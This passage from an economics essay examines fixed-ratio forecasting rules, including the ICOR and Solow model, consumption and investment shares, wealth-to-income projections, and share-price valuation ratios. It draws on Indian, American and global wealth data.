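This version gives capital a weight of one third, as is common in growth accounting of the kind CBO uses. It assumes that the labour force grows 3 percent a year, technology improves 2 percent a year, and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. If the country invests 20 percent of GDP, the economy settles at a capital stock of twice GDP, growth of 5 percent a year and an ICOR of 4.

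Suppose that investment rises permanently to 30 percent of GDP. The fixed-ratio rule forecasts growth of 30 / 4 = 7.5 percent. In the Solow model, capital at first grows 0.30 / 2 − 0.05 = 10 percent a year, so output grows one third of 10 plus two thirds of 5, or 6.7 percent. Because capital is growing faster than output, investment falls relative to the capital stock, and a larger share of it goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Growth in both capital and output then slows.

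| Time since investment rose | Growth with a fixed ICOR of 4 (%) | Growth in the Solow model (%) | Measured ICOR in the Solow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| At once | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 30 years | 7.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Long run | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Growth in the Solow model averages about 6.1 percent a year over the first ten years, so the fixed-ratio forecast is 1.4 percentage points too high and overstates GDP after ten years by about 14 percent. The extra investment eventually leaves output 22 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed, but it does not raise growth permanently.

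The ICOR rises by half in this example, although the investment is just as well chosen and technology improves at the same rate throughout. World Bank and IMF economists routinely treat a high ICOR as a sign of poor investment. Easterly shows that this interpretation can even be the opposite of the truth, since a tax on machinery can lower the ICOR by discouraging investment in physical capital while making the economy less efficient.

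Solow (1994) grants that there is some reason to assume output is proportional to capital, because the capital–output ratio has shown almost no trend. But his own model also produces a steady ratio, because in the long run capital grows at the rate set by labour and technology. That supports Domar's suspicion that the ratio is a result of growth.

The best theoretical defence of a fixed ratio is surplus labour. Arthur Lewis argued in 1954 that poor countries had so many underemployed farm workers that there would always be workers for new factories. Employers can then add workers along with machines, so returns to capital need not diminish until the surplus runs out. Harrod, writing in the 1960s, thought the shortage that mattered was of people qualified to use new technology, and that extra saving would add little to growth without them.

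### A check on short plans

Defenders of the rule in the 1990s made more modest claims. A 1998 World Bank report on Lithuania used the calculation to check whether the country's growth target was consistent with the finance it could obtain. Others argued that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient, so the rule gave the minimum investment needed, and growth also depended on good policies. *Foreign Aid, Conditionality and Ghost of the Financing Gap* replies to critics that the amount of aid a country requires matters as much as how well the country uses it. That argument supports estimating the amount, but it does not justify using a fixed ICOR to do so.

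Any plan with a growth target and an investment share implies an ICOR, so checking whether that value is plausible is reasonable in principle. An implied value of 1 should make a planner question the plan, but it is hard to decide which values to reject. Easterly looked at four-year spells in which growth was at least 7 percent and asked whether investment in the preceding period had been high enough. With an ICOR of 3.5, only 11 percent of the spells had the "necessary" investment. Even with an ICOR of 2, only 49 percent did, so a check at that level would have rejected about half of these spells.

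The defence also depends on using the rule over the period for which it has the least support. Easterly accepts that other researchers have found a robust long-run relationship between investment and growth, and his objection concerns plans of a few years. A ten-year forecast falls between these two horizons. In the Solow example, a permanent rise in investment raises growth over the first decade by less than half as much as the rule predicts.

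### Use in official projections today

The World Bank now offers the Long-Term Growth Model, a set of spreadsheets based on Solow's model that allows for diminishing returns. *Malaysia's Economic Growth and Transition to High Income* uses it, and the World Bank's *Charting a path to future prosperity with the long term growth model* (2022) describes how Bank staff used it to advise Cambodia, which wanted to become a high-income country by 2050. The staff could vary education and productivity growth as well as investment. In a version of the model that treats public capital separately, public investment adds more to growth where the existing stock of public capital is low.

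The old calculation is still used in India. In its Economic Survey for 2024–25, quoted by ThePrint, the government concluded that growth of about 8 percent a year would require investment to rise from about 31 to 35 percent of GDP. A parliamentary panel later recommended the same increase, according to Outlook Business' *Par Panel Pitches for Hike in Investment Rate to 35% of GDP*.

These figures imply an ICOR of 4.4 at the target. Yet the same Survey forecast growth of 6.3 to 6.8 percent for the following year, which implies an ICOR of about 4.7 with investment at 31 percent. At that ratio, 8 percent growth would require investment of about 38 percent of GDP. The 35 percent figure therefore assumes that investment becomes more productive as it increases, whereas diminishing returns would make it less productive. Reforms might raise productivity in this way, but the rule provides no basis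 for expecting it.

The economist Surjit Bhalla estimated in Business Today's *India needs to raise investment rate to 34 35% of GDP* (2026) that investment of 28 to 30 percent of GDP would support long-term growth of about 6.5 percent.

India's recent record shows how much the ratio can change. According to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), growth has reached 8 percent in seven of the years since the national accounts began, and in four of those years investment was around 30 percent of GDP, which implies an ICOR of at most 3.75. Investment has since been higher, but growth has not reached 8 percent. The best recent figure was 7.8 percent in the first quarter of the 2026–27 fiscal year, when investment was 34.3 percent of GDP and the ICOR was therefore 4.4. Applying the earlier ratio would have given a forecast of 9.1 percent. Business Standard suggests that the change may be due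 to government infrastructure spending, which takes longer to raise output.

The Indian government estimates potential growth with growth accounting rather than a fixed capital–output ratio. *State of the Economy*, a chapter of the Economic Survey for 2025–26, puts it at about 7 percent a year, up from the 6.5 percent the government estimated three years earlier. With growth accounting, a rise in investment does not raise the forecast in proportion.

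## Assuming that consumption and investment keep a fixed share of output

The capital–output ratio is one of several ratios that economists have treated as constant. In work published in 1957 and 1961, Nicholas Kaldor listed regularities in the long-run growth of rich economies. Output per worker and capital per worker grew steadily, capital grew about as fast as output, the return on capital did not change much, and the shares of income going to workers and owners of capital were stable. Growth rates differed between countries. In 1961 Lawrence Klein and R. F. Kosobud studied several such quantities, including saving relative to income, under the name "great ratios". Economists now mostly use the name for the shares of output that go to consumption and investment.

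### Why steady growth keeps the shares constant

Suppose that output and capital both grow at a rate g and that a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year. Investment has to replace the worn-out capital and also provide the growth, so

investment / output = (g + δ) × (capital / output).

The investment share is constant if the growth rate, the depreciation rate and the ratio of capital to output are constant. With growth of 5 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and capital equal to twice output, as in the Solow example, the investment share is 20 percent. In an economy without a government or foreign trade, consumption is the other 80 percent.

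The argument for constant shares holds even though actual growth is unsteady. In *Stochastic Trends and Economic Fluctuations*, King, Plosser and colleagues (1991) use a growth model in which productivity follows a random walk. A lasting improvement in productivity eventually raises output, consumption and investment by the same percentage. The shares change while firms build up capital, then return to normal. Output can therefore have a unit root, meaning that it does not return to a fixed growth line, and still be partly predictable from the ratio of consumption to output.

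### From a ratio to a growth forecast

Let y and c be the logarithms of output and consumption, and let m be the average of c − y. If consumption is high relative to output, c − y − m is positive, and the gap can close through faster output growth:

y_{t+1} − y_t = g + a·(c_t − y_t − m) + e_{t+1}.

Economists call this an error-correction equation. The coefficient a is the fraction of the gap that output closes each year. Consumption can also adjust, by growing more slowly than usual, and b is the fraction of the gap that it closes. The total extra growth in output over h years is

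gap × a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^h].

Suppose trend growth is 2 percent a year and a recession leaves output 4 percent below its previous path but consumption only 1 percent below its own. Output is then about 3 percent lower relative to consumption than it was before the recession.

| How the gap closes | Extra output growth, first year (points) | Ten-year growth forecast (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
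| Output closes 30 percent of it each year | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Output and consumption each close 15 percent | 0.45 | 2.15 |
| Output closes 4 percent | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Consumption closes 30 percent | 0 | 2.0 |

Most of the extra growth comes early. In the first row it is 0.9 points in the first year and less than 0.04 points in the tenth, so the ratio is much more useful for forecasting next year's growth than the next decade's.

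The last row illustrates that a high consumption share does not by itself imply a recovery. Households may be spending freely because they expect their incomes to recover, or they may be overspending and about to cut back. The forecast depends on which is more common.

### What postwar American data showed

In the United States, the adjustment came mostly through output. Cochrane (1994), in *Permanent and Transitory Components of GNP and Stock Prices*, found that the ratio of consumption to GNP forecasts GNP growth, while consumption is close to a random walk, so b is near zero. Changes in GNP that left consumption unchanged were almost entirely temporary. Cochrane's explanation is that consumers who don't change their spending expect the change in GNP to be temporary. Cushman's best forecasting model is based on the same idea.

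King and colleagues tested whether the ratios return to an average, using quarterly data for 1949 to 1988. They measured output without government purchases, so forecasting GDP from their ratios requires a separate forecast of those purchases. They rejected a unit root at the 1 percent level for both ratios. They also estimated that a 1 percent rise in output went with a long-run rise of 1.06 percent in consumption and 1.00 percent in investment, close to the equal growth that the theory predicts.

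They then estimated how much of the error in forecasting output came from permanent shocks. With only output, consumption and investment in the model, the share was 58 percent for forecasts one year ahead and 81 percent for forecasts six years ahead. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 27 and 16 percentage points. When they added money, prices and interest rates, the share at horizons of one to five years fell to between 35 and 44 percent. If the simpler model is right, most of the error in a six-year forecast comes from later changes in the trend, which forecasters cannot predict from today's ratio.

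By a rough calculation, the ratio could explain only about 14 percent of the variation in ten-year growth, even in favourable conditions. If the typical gap is 3 percent and output always closes it within the decade, the gap changes average growth by about 0.3 points a year. Average annual growth over ten years has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if each year is independent, and (0.3 / 0.8)² is about 0.14.

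Later data weakened the evidence for fixed ratios. In *New Evidence on Balanced Growth, Stochastic Trends, and Economic Fluctuations*, Whelan (2005) added more recent years and rejected the prediction that real consumption, investment and output grow together. This also weakens the basis for Cochrane's method, which Whelan points out relies on a stable ratio of real consumption to real output.

Whelan argues that real investment grows faster than real output because producers of durable goods, such as machinery and computers, improve their methods faster than other producers, and durable goods make up more of investment than of consumption. Durable goods also become relatively cheaper, so the ratio of consumption to investment can still be stable in current prices, and Whelan proposes using that ratio instead. To derive real investment from it, a forecaster would also have to forecast the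 relative price of investment goods.

### Imposing the ratios on professional forecasts

Clements tested whether the ratios could improve the median forecasts in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. He used forecasts of growth four quarters ahead in consumption, investment and output excluding government purchases, from the 88 quarterly surveys between the third quarter of 1990 and the second quarter of 2012.

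He allowed for unequal growth, using earlier estimates by Whelan. Consumption had to grow 0.95 times as fast as output, and investment 1.35 times as fast. If a survey's forecasts broke one of these rules, he made the smallest adjustment that satisfied it, judged by the size of past forecast errors. The variable that forecasters had predicted less accurately therefore moved more. In the simplest case, where the rule is equal growth and the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, both forecasts become

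(V_y × consumption forecast + V_c × output forecast) / (V_c + V_y),

where V_c and V_y are the variances of past errors for consumption and output. If forecasters expect consumption to grow 2.4 percent and output 3.0 percent, and the output errors have twice the variance, both forecasts become 2.6 percent.

Imposing the consumption rule changed the forecast of quarterly output growth by 0.14 percentage points on average and hardly changed the consumption forecast. The investment rule changed the investment forecast by 0.41 points and the output forecast by 0.10. The table shows the resulting changes in mean squared error, and negative numbers are improvements. The ratio rows cover errors in the long-run combination of the two variables, such as the logarithm of consumption minus 0.95 times the logarithm of output.

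| Forecast four quarters ahead | Change in mean squared error, surveys 1990–2012 | Surveys 1990–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, consumption rule | −2% | +5% |
| Consumption–output ratio | −6% | −7% |
| Output growth, investment rule | +3% | +5% |
| Investment growth, investment rule | +5% | +4% |
| Investment–output ratio | +4% | +3% |

The gain for output growth is tiny, since a 2 percent cut in mean squared error lowers the RMSE by only 1 percent, and it disappears without the surveys from 2006 onwards. The gain for the consumption ratio is larger, at about 7 percent in a 2014 version of Clements's study, and holds in both periods. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and none of the changes in growth forecast accuracy is significant. The investment rule made every forecast in the table less accurate.

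As the horizon lengthens, growth forecasts that use the ratio and those that ignore it approach the same average rate. Their forecasts of the ratio itself still differ, because the first kind returns the ratio to its average while the second keeps it at today's level. Using the ratio can therefore improve forecasts of how a future economy will divide its output more than forecasts of how large the economy will be.

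The test has two weaknesses as evidence about ten-year forecasts. The first is that Whelan published the estimates of 0.95 and 1.35 in 2003, so nobody could have used them in the 1990s. Clements also re-estimated the relationships at each date from the data then available, and found that the results were no more accurate. The second weakness is the short horizon. Clements argues that forecasts four quarters ahead are a reasonable stand-in for long-run ones, because the survey's average forecasts barely change between three and four quarters ahead. From 2009 to 2013 the panel's forecasts of output growth four quarters ahead averaged 2.9 percent at an annual rate, close to the 3.0 percent average for three years ahead. This suggests that forecasters had stopped reacting to current news at that horizon, but it does not show how quickly a gap in the ratio closes over a decade.

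### Do forecasters believe in the ratios?

Clements thought his results for growth rates might mean that forecasters already used the ratios, in which case imposing them would change little. He also noted that the effect on growth might be too small to detect.

Individual forecasts give little evidence that forecasters use the ratios. Clements (2015), in *Forecasters' Disagreement about How the Economy Operates*, studied the survey's individual forecasts from 1990 to 2013. If forecasters believed in the same long-run consumption share, they should disagree less about that share at longer horizons. Their disagreement about growth rates did shrink with the horizon, but their disagreement about the consumption and investment shares grew.

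He also checked the forecasts for error correction. Someone who expects an unusually high consumption share next quarter should expect slower consumption growth afterwards, but nearly all the correlations he calculated to test this had the wrong sign. The evidence is weaker against a belief in very slow adjustment, because forecasters who expected a gap to take decades to close would still disagree more about the ratio a year ahead than about its current level.

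In *Forecast Disagreement about Long-run Macroeconomic Relationships*, Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2022) used the same survey, from 1981 to 2018, to test the suggestion that forecasters already build the ratios into their forecasts, and found evidence against it. They examined forecasts one to four quarters ahead from the 21 forecasters who had answered more than 60 surveys, which gave 84 series for each ratio. If a forecaster ties consumption to output, the ratio of the two forecasts should keep returning to an average. Depending on the statistical test, the ratio did not do so in 67 to 79 percent of the consumption series and 74 to 92 percent of the investment series. The result held when the test no longer required equal growth, so Whelan's two-sector explanation cannot account for it.

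These figures probably overstate how many forecasters ignore the ratios. A forecast for next quarter starts from the latest published data, so the forecast ratio cannot stray far from the actual one for long. Yet Kuang and colleagues found that the actual consumption ratio returned to an average over the same period, while the median forecast of it one quarter ahead did not. This may be partly because the actual ratio uses current figures, whereas the researchers had to join forecasts that refer to many data vintages with different base years. With 60 to 100 observations per forecaster, the tests may also fail to detect a slow return to an average.

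Kuang and colleagues also found that forecasters who did not use the long-run relationships had slightly smaller errors on average than those who did, but the difference was too small to matter economically.

### How far the shares have drifted

In current prices, American consumption rose from about 60 percent of GDP in 1970 to about 68 percent in 2011, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Part of the rise reflects a smaller share for government purchases and a larger trade deficit, both of which the simple growth model leaves out. A forecaster in 1970 who knew the path of GDP exactly, but assumed a fixed share, would have forecast consumption in 2011 about 12 percent too low, an error of 0.3 percentage points a year in consumption growth.

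The ratio of real investment to output drifts faster. If output grows 3 percent a year and investment grows 1.35 times as fast, investment grows about 4 percent a year, and the ratio rises by 11 percent in a decade. Clements's rolling estimates of that multiple rose from the mid-1990s onwards, and he doubts that investment and output have a long-run equilibrium. With data up to 2013, he could reject a unit root in the consumption ratio, but not in the investment ratio once the sample included the 2000s. His test allows for a steady trend, so even rejecting a unit root does not show that consumption's share returns to a fixed average.

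Labour's share of income, one of Kaldor's constants, has also fallen. In American nonfarm business it averaged about 64 percent from 1947 to 2000 and was about 58 percent in 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A lower labour share gives capital more weight in growth accounting. If capital grows 2.4 percent a year and labour 0.3 percent, raising capital's weight from 36 to 42 percent adds 0.13 points to forecast growth. A higher weight on capital also lowers the estimate of past productivity growth, so the increase is smaller in a forecast that assumes productivity will keep growing at its past rate.

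The investment share drifts, and it also moves slowly. In the seven countries for which Lunsford and West had long records of the investment–GDP ratio, the median estimate of how much of a deviation carries over from one year to the next was 0.96. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.91 to 1.00.

| Carry-over from year to year | Share of a gap left after ten years | Years for half the gap to close |
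|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 39% | 7 |
| 0.96 | 66% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 100% | Never |

At the median estimate, a country with an investment share of 24 percent and an average share of 20 percent would be expected to have a share of about 22.7 percent ten years later, so a forecast that assumed a full return to the average would be 2.7 points too low. Lunsford and West group the investment ratio with interest rates and real exchange rates as variables that may have no stable average to return to. For this group, ranges centred on the past average contained only 13 percent of ten-year outcomes in the median case, while ranges centred on the latest value contained 70 percent.

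For a share this persistent, the latest value is a better forecast than the long-run average. But a forecaster who holds the share at its latest value assumes that it won't return to its average, so the ratio no longer helps predict how fast output will grow.

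## Projecting household wealth from a fixed ratio to income

The fixed-ratio rule holds the ratio of household wealth (net worth) to income at its latest value, so it forecasts that wealth will grow at the same rate as income. Applying the rule to the investment share does not produce a growth forecast.

### Income growth plus the change in the ratio

Wealth equals income multiplied by the wealth–income ratio, so

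1 + wealth growth = (1 + income growth) × (1 + growth of the ratio).

At ordinary growth rates, real wealth growth is close to the sum of real income growth and growth in the ratio of wealth to income. If the ratio rises from 5 to 7 in ten years, it grows 3.4 percent a year. With income growing 2 percent a year, wealth then grows about 5.5 percent a year and is 71 percent larger after a decade, compared with 22 percent if the ratio is fixed.

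### Where the ratio settles

Zucman, in *Econ 133*, a set of lecture notes, derives the long-run ratio by assuming that next year's wealth equals this year's wealth plus this year's saving. If s is the share of income saved, g the growth rate of income and β the wealth–income ratio, then

β_{t+1} = (β_t + s) / (1 + g).

The ratio stops changing when β = s/g. With saving at 10 percent of income, Piketty and Zucman (2014), in *Capital is Back*, give a long-run ratio of about 3 if income grows 3 percent a year and about 6 if it grows 1.5 percent. (The exact figures are 3.3 and 6.7.)

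The ratio of wealth to income approaches its long-run value very slowly. Suppose it has settled at 3.3 and income growth then falls from 3 to 1.5 percent a year. After ten years the ratio has closed only 14 percent of the gap to its new long-run value and stands at 3.8. That rise still adds 1.3 points a year to wealth growth, so wealth grows 2.8 percent a year over the decade. This is only slightly slower than before, whereas the fixed-ratio rule would forecast 1.5 percent.

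The formula leaves out asset prices. When houses and shares rise faster than consumer prices, wealth grows without any saving. If the ratio is steady at 5, with saving of 10 percent of income and income growth of 2 percent, and asset prices then rise 2 percent a year faster than other prices, the ratio reaches 6 in ten years. Saving alone could hardly take the ratio from 5 to 7 in a decade, because households would have to save 32 percent of their income.

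Piketty and Zucman found that wealth in eight rich countries rose from 2–3 years of national income in 1970 to 4–6 years in 2010. They attribute this to slower growth in productivity and population, and to a recovery in asset prices after the world wars, helped by policies more favourable to owners of capital. A doubling of the ratio over 40 years adds 1.7 percentage points a year to wealth growth, so a forecaster who held the ratio fixed would have underestimated wealth for decades.

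### Forty years of American wealth

The American ratio divides wealth by disposable (after-tax) income, so it is higher than a ratio to national income. It was 5.35 in late 1946, according to FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Net Worth as a Percentage of Disposable Personal Income*, and 7.94 at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). Both figures include the wealth of charities and other nonprofit organisations.

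The table scores the fixed-ratio rule on forecasts made at the end of 1985, 1995, 2005 and 2015. It assumes the forecaster knew future income growth exactly, so the whole error comes from the change in the ratio. The figures are approximate, and the growth rates could be off by a few tenths of a point. Growth is in percent a year after inflation, and errors are in percentage points.

| Decade | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Income growth | Wealth growth | Error of the fixed-ratio rule |
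|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1995 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| 1995–2005 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 5.7 | −2.3 |
| 2005–2015 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | +0.2 |
| 2015–2025 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | −2.2 |

Even with perfect income forecasts, the average error is −1.2 points and the RMSE is 1.6. The forecast was accurate in only one decade, and that was partly luck. The ratio fell by about a full year's income between 2007 and early 2009, as house and share prices collapsed, but had recovered by 2015. A forecast made in 2007 for 2009 would have been far too high.

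Extrapolating past wealth growth would still have been worse. For the three later decades, repeating the previous decade's growth in wealth gives an RMSE of 3.1 points, against 1.8 for the fixed ratio. Part of that advantage comes from knowing income in advance. If income growth had also been extrapolated from the previous decade, the fixed ratio's RMSE would have been 2.5. Three decades are too few to establish a ranking, but a plausible reason for this one is that rising asset prices in one decade inflate the extrapolated growth rate for the next and don't affect the fixed-ratio forecast.

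Forecasts that assumed the ratio would return to an old average were the least accurate in the latest decade. A forecaster in 2015 who expected it to fall back to its 1946 level would have projected real wealth growth of about 0.7 percent a year, four percentage points too low.

Share prices have a large influence on the American figures because financial assets make up 79 percent of gross household wealth in the United States, compared with 31 percent in Spain, according to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026*. Wealth can also fall for years in a country whose income does not. UBS estimates that, after inflation and in local currency, average wealth per adult fell 23 percent in Britain between the start of 2020 and the end of 2025, while it rose more than 55 percent in South Korea.

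### Five-year forecasts of global wealth

Few institutions publish wealth forecasts. The longest series came from the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which began an annual report on global household wealth in 2010 and usually included a five-year projection. UBS took over the bank and the report in 2023.

In its *Global Wealth Report 2014*, Credit Suisse forecast each country's financial and non-financial wealth separately instead of holding the ratio of wealth to income fixed. For financial wealth, the bank estimated future dividends from company analysts' forecasts and trend GDP growth, then worked out what investors would pay for those dividends if risk appetite and market volatility returned to normal. For housing and other real assets, it used the past relationship between such wealth, GDP and inflation, together with the IMF's forecasts. It had market estimates for 42 countries. Where it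 lacked projections, it assumed that wealth would grow with GDP per person, which is close to the fixed-ratio rule.

In 2014 this method gave wealth growth of 7.0 percent a year, 1.5 points more than forecast GDP growth in current dollars, which would raise world wealth from 3.4 to 3.7 times GDP. Credit Suisse defended the gap by noting that wealth had outgrown GDP by more than two points a year between 2001 and 2007. But over 2001 to 2014 as a whole, wealth had grown slightly more slowly than GDP.

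The forecasts made in 2010 and 2011 were the most optimistic. Private Banker International reported the first, a rise of 61 percent to $315 trillion by 2015, and Credit Suisse (2011) projected a rise of 50 percent in five years. By 2013 the projected rise was nearly 40 percent, according to Bizcommunity's *Global Wealth Report indicates nearly 40% rise in next five years*. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse cuts world wealth outlook on economic slowdown* (2015) reported that the bank had lowered its forecast again that year because the world economy had weakened. The table compares five forecasts with the estimate in the edition published in the target year, in trillions of current dollars.

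| Edition | Wealth at the time | Forecast | Target year | Estimate in the target year | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 195 | 315 | 2015 | 250 | +26% |
| 2011 | 231 | 345 | 2016 | 256 | +35% |
| 2013 | 241 | 334 | 2018 | 317 | +5% |
| 2014 | 263 | 369 | 2019 | 361 | +2% |
| 2015 | 250 | 345 | 2020 | 400 | −14% |

The forecasts seem to go from far too high to too low in five years, but exchange rates and revised data explain much of the change.

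The report converts all wealth into dollars, so exchange rates affect its totals. In the year to mid-2015, world wealth fell 4.7 percent in current dollars but rose 5.1 percent at constant exchange rates, according to Credit Suisse's *瑞信:全球中产阶级的财富净值自2000年以来倍增至80.7万亿美元,占全球财富32%* (2015), a Chinese-language press release. The euro had fallen 19 percent against the dollar and the yen 17 percent. At the previous year's exchange rates, wealth in 2015 would have been about $275 trillion, and the 2010 forecast would have been 14 percent too high instead of 26 percent. The strong dollar also made the starting total for the 2015 forecast unusually low.

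Revisions affect the later forecasts more. The 2018 edition put wealth in mid-2018 at $317 trillion. The 2019 edition, using new data for several countries, raised the figure for the same date to about $352 trillion. Without that revision, wealth in 2019 would have been about $325 trillion, and the 2014 forecast would have been 13 percent too high instead of 2 percent. The 2015 forecast would have been about 4 percent too low instead of 14 percent. The revision changed the error in the 2013 forecast from 5 percent too high to 5 percent too low. The starting points also changed. The 2011 edition put wealth in January 2010 at $203 trillion, whereas the first edition had given $195 trillion for 2010.

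The small error in the 2014 forecast also hides large national errors in opposite directions. Credit Suisse forecast American wealth of $114.5 trillion in 2019, but the later estimate was $106 trillion. It forecast that Chinese wealth would grow 11 percent a year, which implies about $36 trillion in 2019, but the 2019 edition put it at almost $64 trillion, partly because of revised data.

Credit Suisse's projections include inflation, so the same projected growth rate can mean different real gains for households. World wealth grew about 6.5 percent a year in current dollars from 2014 to 2019, when American consumer prices rose about 1.4 percent a year, so real growth was roughly 5 percent. Since the end of 2022 wealth has again grown about 6.5 percent a year in current dollars, but prices have risen 3 percent a year, so real growth has been about 3.4 percent. A forecaster who predicted the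 growth in current dollars exactly in both periods could still have been wrong about real growth by 1.6 percentage points a year in one of them.

Two more recent forecasts have not reached their target dates. Credit Suisse expected global wealth, which was $463.6 trillion at the end of 2021, to rise by $169 trillion, or 36 percent, by 2026, according to The Edge Markets' *Credit Suisse expects global wealth to increase by US$169 trillion by 2026* (2022). Wealth fell to $454.4 trillion the next year, largely because the dollar rose. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2023* (2023) then forecast $629 trillion by 2027.

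UBS estimates that wealth grew 4.2 percent in 2023, 4.6 percent in 2024 and 10.8 percent in 2025. Applied to the 2022 total, these rates give about $549 trillion at the end of 2025, almost exactly on the path to $629 trillion. To meet the earlier forecast, wealth would have to rise about 15 percent in 2026. Currency movements explain part of the strong growth in 2025, as they did the weak result in 2022. The euro rose almost 9 percent against the dollar, and if other European currencies did about the same, this accounts for roughly two of the 10.8 percentage points.

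The 2026 edition is hard to compare with earlier ones. It covers 56 markets, which UBS estimates hold more than 92 percent of world wealth, whereas Credit Suisse covered more than 200 countries. UBS also warns that changes in method rule out some comparisons. UBS sorts adults into four groups whose wealth adds up to $518 trillion, but its regional totals add up to only $492 trillion, because its dollar figure for the Americas is smaller than the region's reported 40.6 percent share implies.

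Forecasters also expected emerging economies' share of wealth to keep rising. Credit Suisse (2018) projected that they would provide 32 percent of the growth in wealth over five years, although they held 21 percent of the total. In the 2026 edition, which uses its own list of 15 emerging markets, their share of total wealth peaks at 29 percent in 2022 and falls to 26 percent by 2025.

### The same rule for share prices

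Investors use a version of the fixed-ratio rule to forecast the return on shares:

real return = dividend yield + real growth of dividends + growth of the price–dividend ratio.

The dividend yield is a year's dividends as a percentage of the share price. If shares yield 2 percent, real dividends grow 2 percent a year and investors keep paying the same multiple of dividends, the real return is 4 percent a year. If the multiple falls by a third over ten years, the return drops by about 4 percentage points a year, to close to zero. The same calculation works with earnings if companies pay out a steady share of their profits.

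The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller argued in 1998 that changes in real share prices over a decade were partly predictable. They divided share prices by average real earnings over the previous ten years, which smooths out the effect of recessions, and found that real share prices had usually done poorly in the decade after this ratio was high. In January 1997 the ratio for large American companies was about 28, compared with a long-run average of about 16. The relationship they estimated implied that real share prices would be about 40 percent lower ten years later.

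In January 2007 real share prices were about 46 percent higher than in January 1997. The ratio was almost the same as ten years earlier, so the forecast failed completely at its stated horizon. Prices had risen much higher in between, and by March 2009 they were about a quarter below their 1997 level after inflation. The same reasoning applied in January 1999 would have produced an excellent forecast.

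The table applies two rules to four starting dates. Both assume real dividends grow 2 percent a year. The first holds the price–earnings ratio fixed, and the second returns it to 16 over the decade. Returns are approximate, in percent a year after inflation, and rounded to the nearest half point.

| Ten years from January | Price–earnings ratio at start | At end | Forecast, ratio fixed | Forecast, ratio returns to 16 | Actual real return |
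|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 28 | 27 | 4 | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| 1999 | 41 | 15 | 3.5 | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| 2010 | 21 | 31 | 4 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 2014 | 25 | 32 | 4 | −0.5 | 9 |

The fixed ratio has an RMSE of about 6 points, and the return to 16 has one of almost 8. Their average errors differ more, at −1.5 points for the fixed ratio and about −7 for the return to 16. These dates are a small selection, and two pairs of decades overlap heavily, so the exact scores mean little. But forecasts that valuations would soon fall did badly in the 2010s. The investment firm GMO, which forecasts returns by assuming that valuations and profit margins go back to normal, expected large American shares to lose money after inflation over the seven years from the end of 2013. They returned about 11 percent a year.

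Valuation-based forecasts therefore have two weaknesses. The long-run average may no longer be the right target, and even if it is, nobody knows when valuations will return to it. A fall in the ratio from 28 to 16 lowers annual price growth by 5.4 percentage points if it takes ten years and by 2.8 points if it takes twenty.

Müller and Watson avoid both problems by ignoring valuations. Their method measures uncertainty from slow movements in the data. Using postwar share returns up to 2014, it gives a ten-year 67 percent range of 1.8 to 15.3 percent a year after inflation, which would turn $100 into between about $120 and $415. The range is about seven times as wide as the one for growth in GDP per person. With data going back to 1926, the 67 percent range is 0.7 to 13.2 percent. The 90 percent range from postwar data is −3.1 to 21.0 percent.

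The real return from the end of 2014 to the end of 2024 was close to 10 percent a year. This is inside all these ranges, but ranges this wide would include most plausible outcomes. They still reflect what past returns alone can establish. Longer horizons narrow the range only a little. For 25 years, the postwar range is 2.6 to 13.8 percent. It would be 3.4 to 11.2 percent if returns were independent from year to year, but postwar returns show slight persistence.

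### Could the ratio stay high?

A permanently higher ratio is quite possible. The value of a share depends on the return that investors require. If dividends grow at a steady rate,

price / dividends = 1 / (required return − dividend growth).

With dividend growth of 2 percent, a fall in the required real return from 6 to 5 percent raises the multiple from 25 to 33. Investors may now accept lower returns because index funds have made it cheap to own hundreds of companies, which reduces risk. Real interest rates also fell for most of the four decades after 1980, which made shares and houses more attractive by comparison. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel adds that newer accounting rules make companies report more of their losses, so today's price–earnings ratios look higher than they would under the old rules.

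For wealth as a whole, slower income growth raises the ratio to income in the s/g formula, which divides the saving rate by the growth rate. In Piketty and Zucman's European data, ratios of 6 to 7 were normal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which suggests that the low ratios of the mid-twentieth century were the exception. Credit Suisse argued in 2011 that ageing populations would want more financial assets, which could also support their prices.

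High asset prices may not last. In October 1929, days before the crash, the leading American economist Irving Fisher said that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau. Required returns and taxes can rise as well as fall, and UBS's chief economist expects governments to look for ways to use private wealth to lower the cost of their debts. But warnings about high prices have often come years too early. Credit Suisse (2017) cautioned that high prices might slow the growth of wealth, and the American ratio of wealth to income is much higher now than it was then.

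Even a permanent rise in the ratio of wealth to income would not justify extrapolating the growth in wealth that came with it. Once investors have accepted a lower return, that change stops pushing up share prices. Wealth then grows with income, plus whatever the ratio's slow adjustment towards s/g (the saving rate divided by the growth rate) adds. A forecaster who expects the new ratio to last should therefore project roughly the same growth in wealth as the fixed-ratio rule, with lower returns on shares than in the past.

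The starting point matters a great deal at present because the ratio of wealth to income is at a record. American household net worth rose by $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 to $195.9 trillion, or 8.28 times disposable income, according to the Federal Reserve. If real income grows 2 percent a year for the next ten years, a fixed ratio implies that real wealth will grow at the same rate. If the ratio returned to its 2015 level of about 6.4, real wealth would shrink by 0.6 percent a year. For real wealth to grow almost 4 percent a year, the ratio would have to reach 10.

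## Why ten-year forecasts miss

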